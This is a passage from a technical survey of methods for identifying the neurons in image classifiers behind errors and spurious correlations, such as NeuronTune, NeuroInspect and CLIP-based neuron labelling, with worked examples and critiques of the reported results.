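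DeepInspect also flags pairs of classes, not individual neurons. One could pick out the neurons that contribute most to the distance between the two classes, but those are the ones that keep the classes apart.

### The score in NeuronTune

Zheng and colleagues return to wrong and right predictions within one true class, and add a mathematical argument for reading the difference as bias. Their score for neuron $i$ and class $y$ is

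$$\delta_i^{y}=\text{Med}(\text{activation on wrong predictions})-\text{Med}(\text{activation on right predictions})$$

They flag the neuron if the score is positive for any class, then silence the flagged neurons and retrain the decision layer.

The argument starts from a simplified world in which an image has two parts. The core part $x_{\text{core}}$ describes the object and the spurious part $x_{\text{spu}}$ describes its surroundings. The label $y$ is a number, which we can take to be $+\mu$ for waterbirds and $-\mu$ for landbirds. The two parts relate to it as follows:

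$$y=\beta\cdot x_{\text{core}}+\text{noise},\qquad x_{\text{spu}}=(2a-1)\,\gamma\,y+\text{noise}$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed lists of coefficients. The switch $a$ is 1 when the usual correlation holds, as for a waterbird on water, and 0 when it breaks. It is 1 with a probability $p$ close to 1. The model is linear, so a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the two parts:

$$e_i=w_{\text{core}}\cdot x_{\text{core}}+w\cdot x_{\text{spu}}$$

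Substituting the second relation into this gives, apart from noise,

$$e_i = w_{\text{core}}\cdot x_{\text{core}}+(2a-1)\,y\,(\gamma\cdot w)$$

The product $\gamma\cdot w$ measures how the neuron responds to the background. With waterbirds as the positive class, it is positive for water neurons and negative for land neurons.

Now take the waterbirds, for which $y=\mu$. Most of those that the network gets right are on water ($a=1$), so their median activation is about $c+\mu(\gamma\cdot w)$, where $c$ is the average contribution of the core part. Most of those it gets wrong are on land ($a=0$), so their median is about $c-\mu(\gamma\cdot w)$. Subtracting the first from the second removes $c$:

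$$\delta_i^{y}\approx-2\mu(\gamma\cdot w)$$

With $\mu=1$ and $\gamma\cdot w=-0.3$, the neuron's activation is 0.3 above $c$ on the errors and 0.3 below $c$ on the correct predictions, so its score is +0.6. A water neuron with $\gamma\cdot w=+0.3$ would score −0.6.

So within this model, a positive score among waterbirds identifies a land neuron. It doesn't show that the neuron contributes to the errors, because the score doesn't include the neuron's weight in the decision layer. A land neuron can score +0.6 whether it lowers the model's waterbird output, which helps cause the errors, or raises it, which helps prevent them. In the last layer, a developer can tell these cases apart by reading the weights.

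### Do the assumptions hold?

The derivation requires most errors to occur where the spurious correlation fails. Zheng and colleagues prove that this happens in their model when $p$ exceeds 3/4, the core relation is much noisier than the spurious one, and the network makes few errors where the spurious correlation holds.

If the rest of the model is right, the network only has to be wrong more often on land than on water for the score to have the right sign, because land backgrounds then make up a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions. The size of the score is less reliable. If 95% of the waterbirds are on water, land backgrounds make up most of the errors only when the error rate on land is more than 19 times that on water. With error rates of 40% on land and 5% on water, only about 30% of the errors would be on land. Both medians would then come mostly from waterbirds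 on water, and the score could be close to zero. The balanced validation set of Waterbirds avoids this problem, but a developer with ordinary data may not have a balanced set.

There is evidence that errors are concentrated where correlations break. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, examined the training images that a first round of training left misclassified, on four datasets. Images from the worst group were 2.2 to 15.9 times as frequent among these errors as in the training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified Waterbirds image with another from the same group and retrained, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The group an image belongs to therefore seems to matter more than the particular image. But images from the worst group can still be a minority of the errors. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so even at 15.9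 times their normal share they would be 19% of all errors. Their share of the waterbird errors alone, which is what the score depends on, would be higher.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the core part contributes equally to wrong and right predictions. It is safer in Waterbirds, because the birds are pasted onto their backgrounds. According to *ExMap* (2024), the waterbird class consists of listed seabirds and waterfowl, whatever the background, so a pelican should look much the same on either one. In natural photographs, seabirds on open water might well be further away and look smaller.

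Even with pasted backgrounds, the misclassified birds are not a random selection. A network is more likely to be wrong about a bird whose bill is hidden or whose plumage is misleading. If the core part contributes $c_{\text{wrong}}$ on the errors and $c_{\text{right}}$ on the correct predictions, the score becomes

$$\delta_i^{y}\approx(c_{\text{wrong}}-c_{\text{right}})-2\mu(\gamma\cdot w)$$

A neuron that responds to brown plumage and ignores backgrounds has $\gamma\cdot w=0$. If misclassified waterbirds tend to be brown and this raises its activation by 0.6, it scores +0.6, the same as the land neuron. The network has confused two kinds of bird that look alike, but the score makes this look like reliance on a spurious feature. A neuron that does respond to backgrounds can also get a low score. If a land neuron with $\gamma\cdot w=-0.3$ also responds to clearly visible bills, that response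 might be 0.7 lower on the errors, which would bring its score to −0.1.

This might already have happened on CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces. Zheng and colleagues report that, for the blond class, the images that most activated the flagged neurons tended to have slightly darker hair or backgrounds. Darker hair is a legitimate reason to answer "not blond". They conclude from heatmaps that the neurons mostly represent the face, which would make them irrelevant to hair colour, but it is hard to tell whether the neurons represent the face or darker hair.

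They know that a flagged neuron may mix core and spurious features. But they argue that, in a well-defined task, a neuron flagged for one class can't be a core contributor to another. The plumage neuron is a counterexample, because it misleads the network about brown waterbirds but may still be one of the best signs of a landbird.

Linearity is another simplification, because real neurons combine features nonlinearly. Zheng and colleagues therefore allow for a threshold above zero, though they normally leave it at zero. They also take absolute values of the activations, a step that the theorem doesn't include. If $c=0$ in the example above, the activations of +0.3 and −0.3 both become 0.3, and the score falls from 0.6 to zero. Taking absolute values makes no difference in networks whose activations can't be negative, such as a standard ResNet-50.

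A score based on medians misses a neuron that responds to something found in fewer than half the images in each group. Suppose a neuron responds to bamboo but not to broadleaf forest, and is active on 44% of the waterbird errors and 20% of the correct predictions. In both groups, its median activation is the value for a picture without bamboo, so its score is about zero, while Tarantula would give it 0.69.

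Zheng and colleagues also prove that silencing the flagged neurons and retraining brings the model closer to an unbiased one, but the proof has a gap. In their biased model, the spurious part has a weight $z$ close to 1 and the core part has a weight of $1-z$. They also assume that every neuron responds about equally to the two parts. Summed over all the neurons, the two weights must then be about equal, so $z$ is about one half. In the proof, the core weight is $z$ away from its ideal value before retraining and $1-z$ away afterward, which is no improvement when $z$ is one half. Any benefit from silencing the neurons therefore has to be shown by experiment.

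### Waterbirds from both sides

The network can be wrong about landbirds too. For them $y=-\mu$, and putting this into the equation for the activation reverses the sign:

$$\delta_i^{y}\approx+2\mu(\gamma\cdot w)$$

Land neurons get positive scores among waterbirds, and water neurons get them among landbirds. We can check this with the imagined network from earlier in the section by giving each of these neurons an activation of 1 on its own background and 0 on the other.

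| Neuron | Class | Median, wrong | Median, right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Waterbird | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Water | Landbird | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Land | Waterbird | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Land | Landbird | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A water neuron is thus highly active on the waterbirds that the network classifies correctly, and it can be identified as a source of bias only from the landbirds that the network misclassifies. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern on the real dataset, where the neurons they flagged for landbirds mainly represented water backgrounds and those they flagged for waterbirds mainly represented land.

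This matters when a bias is one-sided. Imagine a network that uses water as evidence for waterbirds but recognises landbirds so easily that it never misclassifies them, even on water. There would be no landbird errors to help identify the water neuron. Among waterbirds, the neuron would have a negative score, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a sign of relevance to the class. Yet the network may be misclassifying waterbirds on land because that neuron is inactive, as in the gull example.

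In the idealised model, every neuron that responds to the background at all has a positive score in one of the two classes, whatever its role, so a rule that flags neurons with a positive score in any class will flag all of them. Neurons that respond to nothing relevant will also have small scores by chance. If these scores are equally likely to be positive or negative, independently in each class, three quarters of such neurons will be positive in at least one class and so be flagged. In a simulation with one core, one spurious and one pure noise dimension, Zheng and colleagues suppressed the noise dimension along with the spurious one.

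A permutation test would give a better threshold than zero. It would shuffle the "right" and "wrong" marks among the images of each class many times, recompute the scores, and flag only neurons whose real scores are larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. This would help screen out differences due to chance, but not those due to plumage.

### Wrong labels and hard images

If an image has the wrong label, a correct classification counts as an error. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet have incorrect labels. The kit fox is a species, but 92% of the images in the class "kit fox" show young foxes of other species.

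Suppose someone flips 10% of the labels in the Waterbirds validation set at random, and the imagined network makes the same predictions as before. About 93 landbirds are now labelled "waterbird", and the network classifies about 83 of them as landbirds. It also misclassifies about 54 correctly labelled waterbirds. So around 60% of the apparent waterbird errors are pictures of landbirds that the network got right. A neuron active on all landbirds and no waterbirds would have a median of 1 on these errors and 0 on the correct predictions. NeuronTune would flag it with the highest possible score for waterbirds, even though it correctly distinguishes the two kinds of bird. NeuronTune would still flag the land neuron too, so in this case the noise adds false positives but doesn't prevent the method from finding the neuron behind the bias.

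Methods that retrain a network on its errors show how much damage wrong labels can do. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) tested SELF, which retrains the decision layer on misclassified images. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 92.8% with clean labels to 7.6% when 10% of the labels were flipped. SELF is especially vulnerable because it keeps the images that the network misclassified most confidently, which are the most likely to be mislabeled. For a method that keeps all the errors and the correct predictions too, accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 79.3%.

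Stromberg and colleagues' remedy is to relabel each image, before collecting the errors, with the majority label of its nearest neighbours in the second-last layer. This brought SELF back to 89.6%. It is risky when searching for biased neurons, because a network that relies on backgrounds may place waterbirds on land among the landbirds. The cleaning would then relabel them as landbirds and remove the errors caused by the bias. That doesn't seem to have happened much on Waterbirds, where cleaning labels that were already correct changed SELF's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

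Even when the labels are correct, some errors are uninformative. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) warns that an error set can also contain unlearnable examples, and proposes removing outliers from it before retraining. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), on telling apart similar categories such as bird species, sorts hard images into four types: those showing a class that closely resembles another, those with a distracting second subject, those showing an appearance that is rare in the training data, and those of poor quality.

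These types affect the score differently. Poor pictures weaken the core features, so a neuron that responds to blur may get a positive score in every class. Resemblance between classes makes the score flag the wrong neurons, like the plumage neuron. Rare appearances are closer to bias, because the network fails on a recognisable kind of image after seeing too few examples of it. Removing these images as outliers would discard part of what the search is meant to find. The activations alone can't separate these cases, so someone has to look at the misclassified images before treating a high score as a sign of bias.

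## Which neurons would have to change to correct an error?

The scores so far compare groups of images, so they depend on the choice of comparison set and combine errors that may have different causes. Another approach is to take each misclassified image separately, look for the smallest change in its activations that would make the network classify it correctly, and flag the neurons whose activations have to change.

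NeuroInspect does this for the neurons that feed the decision layer. Ju and colleagues leave the network as it is and add a change $\omega_j$ to the activation $a_j$ of each neuron. All the changes start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{CE}\big(h(a+\omega),\,y\big)+0.1\sum_j|\omega_j|+0.01\sqrt{\sum_j\omega_j^2}$$

Here $h$ is the decision layer and $y$ is the true class. The first term, the cross-entropy, gets smaller as the network gives the true class a higher probability. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total amount of change and keeps most of the changes at zero. The third, the L2 penalty, is lower when the change is spread over several neurons than when it is all in one.

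A positive $\omega_j$ means that the neuron's activation was too low for the right answer, and a negative one means that it was too high. The search needs the errors and their true labels but no correct predictions.

### The smallest repair is not unique

Suppose a network has three neurons before the decision layer and constants of zero, and it chooses the wrong class by 3 to 2.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight to right class | Weight to wrong class | Change that closes the gap alone |
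|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Logit | | 2 | 3 | |

Neuron 3 has equal weights to both classes, so the search leaves it alone, whereas activity counts could flag it.

Neurons 1 and 2 are harder to separate. Raising neuron 1 by 0.5 brings both logits to 3, and lowering neuron 2 by 0.5 brings both to 2, so a slightly larger change in either neuron corrects the error. Raising neuron 1 by 0.25 and lowering neuron 2 by 0.25 also makes the logits equal. The L1 penalty is the same in all three cases because the total change is always 0.5. The L2 penalty is smallest for the even split, so NeuroInspect would report that neuron 1 was insufficient and neuron 2 excessive to the same degree, which reflects the penalty rather than evidence from the image.

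Minimizing the loss also doesn't give the smallest possible repair. Each unit of change adds a penalty of about 0.1 and moves the gap between the logits by 2, so the search continues until the wrong class has a probability of only about 5%. By then the total change is about 1.9, nearly four times what is needed to close the gap. Going past the decision boundary can be deliberate. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) searches for changes to the input instead of the neurons, and requires the corrected input to clear the boundary by a fixed margin.

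### From single errors to a ranking

To get from single images to a class, Ju and colleagues take the five top-ranked neurons for each of the class's errors and rank neurons by how often they appear in these top fives. They examine the neurons that appear for at least 3% of the errors, using generated images to show what each one responds to. A person then decides which neurons represent false correlations. In their experiments on flowers and food, they picked three of the top 30 neurons by hand.

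Counting across errors should remove neurons that matter for only one odd picture. But it can't correct a fault that all the searches share, and in a task with only two classes there is a serious one. The cross-entropy then depends only on the gap between the two logits, and changing neuron $j$ moves that gap by

$$\omega_j\,(w_{\text{right},j}-w_{\text{wrong},j})$$

This expression doesn't include the neuron's activation on the image, so the search changes the neurons with the largest difference in weights the most. The same neurons therefore rank highest for every misclassified waterbird, and they would also rank highest for the waterbirds that the network classified correctly. On Waterbirds, which Ju and colleagues used as a test, a developer could in principle get the same ranking by sorting the neurons by this difference, without looking at any errors.

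The introduction's example of a gull in front of bamboo shows how this can mislead. The weights of the bill neuron differ by 3, those of the foliage neuron by 3 in the opposite direction, and those of the water neuron by 2. With NeuroInspect's settings, the search would raise the bill neuron and lower the foliage neuron by equal amounts, and leave the water neuron unchanged. It would label the bill neuron "insufficient", even though it was fully active and the only neuron supporting the right answer.

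With many classes, the images do affect the ranking, because the wrong classes that compete with the right one vary from image to image. The ranking then partly reflects which confusions are common. Even so, a neuron's activation on an image does not directly influence whether the search changes that neuron.

### Limiting the change to what an image could contain

NeuroInspect's loss doesn't prevent the search from lowering an activation below zero, a value that many networks can't produce, or from raising it far above anything a real image would cause. Searches on pixels have a similar problem. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that gradient-based methods tend to produce adversarial examples, in which changes too small to see greatly alter the prediction. Such a change corrects the answer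 without meaningfully explaining the error.

Ju and colleagues adapted their loss from a method that does have limits, introduced in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021). The method changes named concepts instead of neurons. For each of 170 concepts, such as "snow", "stripes" or "blurriness", Abid and colleagues collected about 100 images with the concept and 100 without it, then trained a simple classifier on the activations. The classifier gives a direction in activation space that corresponds to more of that concept. The method then searches for a small set of concepts to add or remove so that the network gives the right answer.

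Two rules keep the changes realistic. The search can't add a concept the image already contains or remove one it lacks, and it can't add more of a concept than the training images showed. In the gull example, the first rule would stop the search from adding more bill, leaving the foliage as the best explanation.

Abid and colleagues tested the method on networks with known faults. They trained 20 networks to recognise five animals, each time showing one animal only with a particular object or setting, such as dogs in snow. They then used the method to explain errors on pictures of that animal without the object or setting. The method ranked that object or setting among its top three explanations for 95% of the errors on average, compared with 4% when they ran the same pictures through a network trained without the planted correlation.

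This is some of the best evidence that a search for repairs can find the source of an error, because the experimenters knew the source in advance and the control ruled out that the method always suggests snow for pictures of dogs without snow. However, a concept's direction combines many neurons, so the test doesn't show that the method could have identified particular neurons. The method can also suggest only concepts that someone has supplied. When the planted concept was missing from the list, the method suggested related concepts or ones that often occur with the planted one.

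Its results on real data have weaker controls. Abid and colleagues trained a network on skin conditions using a dataset with 259 pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and only 24 on dark skin. The network misclassified 24 test pictures of the condition on dark skin. For 23 of them, "dark skin" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help the network reach the right answer. This fits the imbalance in the training data, but all of these pictures show dark skin. Telling whether the concept separates errors from successes would require a comparison with correctly classified pictures.

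A method can also take the new values from real images instead of limiting the changes by rule. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces features of a misclassified image with similar features from correctly classified ones, starting with the feature that seems to contribute most to the error and continuing until the prediction is right. Although each new feature comes from a real image, the combination may still be unrealistic.

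### A template of necessary filters

Tariq and Zia (2025), in *Leveraging counterfactual concepts for debugging and improving CNN model performance*, start from correct predictions and treat departures from them as signs of error. They use a method from *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers* (2025) that predicts the smallest set of filters in the last convolutional layer that the network needs to keep its prediction for a given image. For each class, they collect these sets from training images that the network classified correctly with more than 90% confidence, forming a template of the filters that normally matter.

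For a new image, they compare the necessary filters with the template of the class the network predicted, and flag the prediction as a possible mistake if the overlap is low. They tested this on a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained to distinguish 200 bird species. It misclassified 1,769 of 5,764 test images. One version of the check caught 541 of these errors (31%) and wrongly flagged 256 correct predictions. Another caught 680 (38%) and wrongly flagged 370.

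About two thirds of the flagged predictions were therefore wrong, compared with 31% of all predictions. But both versions skipped predictions with more than 90% confidence, which are more likely to be right anyway. Tariq and Zia don't compare the check with flagging the least confident predictions, so it is unclear how much the filters add.

They then retrained the network with two extra loss terms, one rewarding activation of the filters in the true class's template and the other penalising activation of other filters. They report an improvement of 1–2%. In the detailed results, accuracy rose from 69.48% to 70.64%, but ordinary retraining without the extra terms reached 70.2%, so the templates account for about 0.4 points, or 25 test images. This gain came from the best of eight settings, three of which did no better than ordinary retraining.

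Accuracy on individual species changed much more. The network recognised 70% of boat-tailed grackles, up from 30%, but only 30% of American crows, down from 50%. Each species has about 29 test images, so the drop for crows is only about six images. Tariq and Zia suggest that the network may have recognised some species partly through biases that the retraining removed.

That may be true for crows, but a template can also preserve a bias. On Waterbirds, a template built from confident correct predictions would probably include the neurons that respond to water. A waterbird on land would then differ from the template, and retraining would tend to make the network rely on water even more. Tariq and Zia acknowledge that the templates are only as good as the network they come from. Their network had 99% accuracy on the training images and 69.5% on the test images, so the filters that mattered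 in training were a poor guide to new images.

### Ranking weights instead of activations

An error can also be corrected by changing the weights, which makes it possible to rank those instead. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, measure how sensitive the loss on an image is to each weight $\theta_i$:

$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

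They average this over the weights of each filter. They then subtract the filter's mean over the validation set and divide by its standard deviation, because early filters have large values on almost every image. A high result means the loss on this image is unusually sensitive to that filter, which is called a salient filter.

This can produce a very different ranking from a search over activations. In the decision layer, the sensitivity to a weight is proportional to the activation of the neuron it comes from. In the three-neuron example, neurons 2 and 3 would tie for first place and neuron 1 would score half as much. A search over activations misses neuron 3 and can't distinguish neurons 1 and 2. *FairFLRep* uses this kind of sensitivity, whereas Levin and colleagues score convolutional filters, which have no such simple formula.

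They first tested the salient filters by switching them off. On the ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, switching off about 30 of the most salient filters corrected 12% of the errors, the best result for any number of filters. Switching off random filters corrected fewer, so the salient filters have some link to the errors. Most errors remained, perhaps partly because removing a filter can't supply a missing feature. The score also ignores the sign of the sensitivity, so a salient filter may support the right answer.

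In a second test, the researchers compared the saliency profiles of different images. The images with profiles most like that of a misclassified image were mostly misclassified too, and involved the same two classes. For example, the nearest neighbours of a Great Pyrenees image that the network had labelled a kuvasz (a similar white dog) showed the same mistake or the reverse. Neighbours chosen by activations looked more alike, but the network had classified most of them correctly.

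Levin and colleagues conclude that images misclassified for similar reasons share salient filters. But some of the similarity follows from the calculation. The error signal passed back from the decision layer depends largely on the weights of the two confused classes. The reverse mistake gives this signal the opposite sign, but taking absolute values removes that difference. Two errors can therefore have similar profiles because they involve the same classes, even if different features caused them. Some groups do suggest a more specific reason. In one group of beagles and basset hounds, the pictures were taken from above or left out the legs, and leg length is a major difference between the breeds.

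The 2021 version of *Where do Models go Wrong?* also reports that 89.0% of the neighbours of correctly classified images were themselves correct, compared with 10.8% for errors. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Its sensitivities are therefore near zero too, and all such images have nearly the same profile.

In the strongest test, Levin and colleagues took a single training step on one misclassified image at a time, updating only some of the network's filters. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as updating the whole network. It also corrected more of each image's neighbours in a separate test set than updating random filters did. These neighbours were all misclassified to begin with, so this measure can't detect damage to correct predictions. According to the 2021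 version, the retraining did introduce new errors.

In one example, the network gave a photograph of a great white shark a 78% probability of being a killer whale and a 4% probability of being a shark. The regions that most affected the salient filters contained a seal and a boat. Covering only the seal did not correct the prediction, but covering both raised the probability of a shark to 44% and lowered that of a killer whale to 24%. Pasting the seal and boat into 40 other shark pictures made "killer whale" more likely in 39 of them, but only by 3.75 percentage points on average, a much smaller effect than in the original picture.

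A more recent experiment casts doubt on using such gradients to decide what to repair. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) divided a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers and used gradients on misclassified images to choose three groups to retrain. Pasichnyk had claimed in an earlier version of the paper that this worked, but then tried all 35 possible choices of three groups. The gradients' choice ranked 11th, which is no better than chance. Choices that included the top-ranked group did better on average than those that didn't, and retraining the lowest-ranked groups did the most harm. The experiment used a small network and ranked layers instead of filters, so it doesn't refute Levin and colleagues, but it shows why a comparison with a few random choices may not be enough.

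### What does "responsible" mean?

Ju and colleagues describe their flagged neurons as responsible for mistakes, and Levin and colleagues use the same word for salient filters. Their evidence is that changing these neurons or filters can correct the answer, which doesn't show that they produced the error.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define two kinds of explanation that help make this precise. One is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the network's answer when everything else is erased. The other is a minimal set whose erasure changes the answer. A set is minimal if no concept can be removed from it without losing that effect, and an image can have many such sets. For trucks that a ResNet-18 misclassified, they found an average of 7 to 421 sets of the second kind per image,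 depending on the search and erasure methods. A real network can therefore have many more alternatives than the three-neuron example. To deal with this, they count how often sets recur across images, much as NeuroInspect counts neurons.

To identify the neuron that produced an error, we need some idea of what its activation should have been. Suppose the three neurons usually have activations of 1.2, 1 and 1 on correctly classified images of the right class. Then on the misclassified image, neuron 2 was normal and neuron 1 was unusually low. Restoring neuron 1 to its normal value gives logits of 3.4 and 3, which corrects the error, so neuron 1's low activation is the better explanation. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* similarly changes exceptional features to values that are normal for the other class. The answer again depends on which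 images are used for comparison and what is held fixed.

Even an unusual activation may not be the source of an error. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) sorted 145 errors of a ResNet-18 by whether they arose in the earlier layers, which extract features, or the later layers, which use them. It attributed 61 to the earlier layers and 84 to the later ones, though these counts depend on where one divides the network. If an error arises in the later layers, changing the activations that reach them may correct the answer only by compensating for bad weights. In the three-neuron example, the gap would close if the weight connecting neuron 3 to the correct class were 2 instead of 1, but no change to neuron 3's activation could close it.

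## How is the meaning of a flagged neuron found, and does it hold on errors?

All of these rankings produce a list of numbered neurons that still need labels. The labels usually come from the images that activate each neuron most strongly, but the misclassified images may activate it only moderately, and for a different reason. In that case, the label will be wrong for the errors the developer is trying to explain.

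### From annotated regions to CLIP

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses photographs in which people have marked which pixels belong to which concept. It marks the positions where a convolutional neuron is most active and compares that area with the area of each concept:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

If the neuron's area covers 100 positions, grass covers 150 and they share 50, the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25. The concept with the highest overlap becomes the label. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) point out in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the method uses only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations and can't detect a concept that is missing from the annotations.

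Later methods replaced the annotations with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and the other does the same for text, so that matching images and texts get similar embeddings. CLIP-Dissect records a neuron's activation on each image in a large set and uses CLIP to measure how similar each image is to each candidate word. It then labels the neuron with the word whose similarities best follow the activations. A common version considers only the 100 images that activate the neuron most.

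This works well for neurons that respond to one nameable thing. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *MICLIP* on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, where the correct label for each neuron is the name of its class. CLIP-Dissect chose the right name from 1,000 class names 95.6% of the time. Hidden neurons have no known correct labels to check against, and nothing in training requires each of them to respond to a single thing.

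### Generating an image for a chosen class

NeuroInspect avoids collecting images by generating them. Its technique, CLIP-Illusion, starts from random noise and adjusts the image $I$ to maximise

$$\big(\text{CLIP}(I,c)+\varepsilon\big)\,\big(a_n(I)+\gamma\,\text{logit}_c(I)\big)$$

Here $a_n$ is the neuron's activation, $c$ is a class the developer chooses, and $\text{CLIP}(I,c)$ is the similarity between the image and the class name. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the class score, and $\varepsilon$ limits CLIP's influence. The method then masks the parts of the image that barely activate the neuron.

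Choosing the class helps with polysemantic neurons, because each class can reveal a different response. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, Ju and colleagues obtained long diagonal lines with classes such as "suspension bridge", round holes with classes such as "saltshaker", and animal faces with classes such as "orangutan". In a flower classifier, the technique revealed a neuron that responded to a watermark on pictures of sweet peas.

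They also asked 20 lay people and 8 computer-vision practitioners which of three visualisations was easiest to understand, for 20 classes:

| | Standard visualisation | Class added, without CLIP | CLIP-Illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 17.4% | 39.9% | 42.7% |
| Practitioners | 3.8% | 16.3% | 80.0% |

Among lay people, the 3-point advantage from adding CLIP could easily be chance, since 20 people judging 20 classes make at most 400 choices. The study also measured preference rather than accuracy. The question named the class, and CLIP-Illusion makes the image look more like that class, so the image would be easier to recognise even if it misrepresented the neuron. CLIP can also add unrelated content. When the prompt for a brass instrument included the synonym "trump", the generated image sometimes contained Donald Trump's face.

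CLIP-Illusion may also miss what the neuron responds to in misclassified images. It produces an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible for the chosen class, but a misclassified image of that class may activate the neuron weakly and through some other feature.

### SemanticLens and a melanoma detector

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) labels all the neurons in a network at once. For each neuron, SemanticLens takes the images that activate the neuron most (30 are enough on ImageNet), crops each to the part that accounts for the activation, and averages their CLIP embeddings. It then compares this average with the embedding of each candidate label. If no candidate matches better than an empty text, the neuron stays unlabelled.

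The unlabelled neurons can be the important ones. Three neurons that an ImageNet classifier used to recognise oxen matched none of the labels on the list. When Dreyer and colleagues looked at the images by hand, they found that the neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. A list of expected concepts will tend to omit the unexpected ones that a search for bias is meant to find.

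They also audited a VGG-16 that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. This time they used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, and their list included both signs that dermatologists look for and known artefacts such as rulers and hairs. They found neurons for red skin, blue band-aids and measuring scales. The network used red skin and band-aids strongly as evidence against melanoma, and measuring scales slightly more as evidence for it.

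Dreyer and colleagues then tried two repairs. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer, chosen by their labels, and separately retrained the network with artefacts pasted onto random training images. Both raised accuracy on images without artefacts, from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanomas. But only retraining made the network much less sensitive to artefacts. After the removal, adding a red tint to images of other conditions still lowered accuracy on them by over 20%.

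This result suggests that the labels were incomplete, because the network must have responded to redness through neurons without the "red skin" label. It is also odd that the red tint made the network less likely to get the other conditions right. If red skin counts as evidence against melanoma, the tint should have helped. An artificial tint may affect the network differently from naturally red skin, but then "red skin" is too broad a label for the neurons that Dreyer and colleagues removed.

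### Contrasting images and testing guesses

Images that activate a neuron often share something that has nothing to do with the activation. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. Their method pairs each strongly activating image with the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below average, such as a cat without a carton. It then subtracts what the pair has in common:

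$$v=\phi^{+}-\gamma\,\langle\phi^{+},\phi^{-}\rangle\,\phi^{-}$$

Here $\phi^{+}$ and $\phi^{-}$ are the CLIP embeddings of the two images, scaled to length 1, and $\langle\phi^{+},\phi^{-}\rangle$ is their similarity. With $\gamma=1$ the method removes everything in the first embedding that points in the direction of the second, and with $\gamma=0$ it removes nothing. The rest of the procedure follows SemanticLens, except that stronger activations count for more in the average. The pairs also help produce candidate labels, because a model that can describe images can compare the two sets and describe what appears only in the first.

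Bouanani and colleagues tested the labels by generating images from each one and measuring how strongly those images activated the neuron. For a ResNet-50, the images reached an average of 34% of the neuron's maximum activation, compared with 28% for SemanticLens labels. Subtraction can also remove too much. One unit that responded to elephants was labeled "elephant tree", a plant, because the contrasting images showed other animals and the method subtracted the features those animals share with elephants.

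The method also labelled 64 sparse-autoencoder features of a CLIP model for skin lesions. These features are directions in activation space rather than single neurons. Several methods labelled one feature as a magnified view of hair. The contrasting images had the same magnification, so the new method discarded that label and gave "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. On average, though, full subtraction did slightly worse than CLIP-Dissect, with a correlation of 0.22 between label and activation compared with 0.23. Skin images look so alike that subtracting one from another removes most of the useful information. With $\gamma=0.5$ the correlation rose to 0.25, but the uncertainty on each figure is about 0.02. Unlike the SemanticLens audit, this test covered only the labels, so it doesn't show whether any of these features affected a diagnosis.

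*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) finds a neuron's label by trial and error. A language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. The language model uses the scores so far to make another proposal, ten times in all. It then attempts a broader summary. For one neuron, the search started from labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". About a quarter of the winning labels were not in the initial vocabulary of ImageNet classes.

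The labels score very differently on two of the tests in *LINE*. The first measures how well a neuron's activation separates generated pictures of its label from unrelated images. LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The second measures how well the neuron's activation on ordinary images correlates with how closely each image matches the label. LINE again scored highest, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. So a label can describe something that reliably activates a neuron and still be of little use for predicting how active the neuron will be on a given photograph, which is what matters when that photograph is misclassified.

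### How much of a neuron's effect lies at the top?

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the strongest activations matter. They set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much this changed the accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. They then ranked the images by how strongly each activated the neuron and added up the absolute changes.

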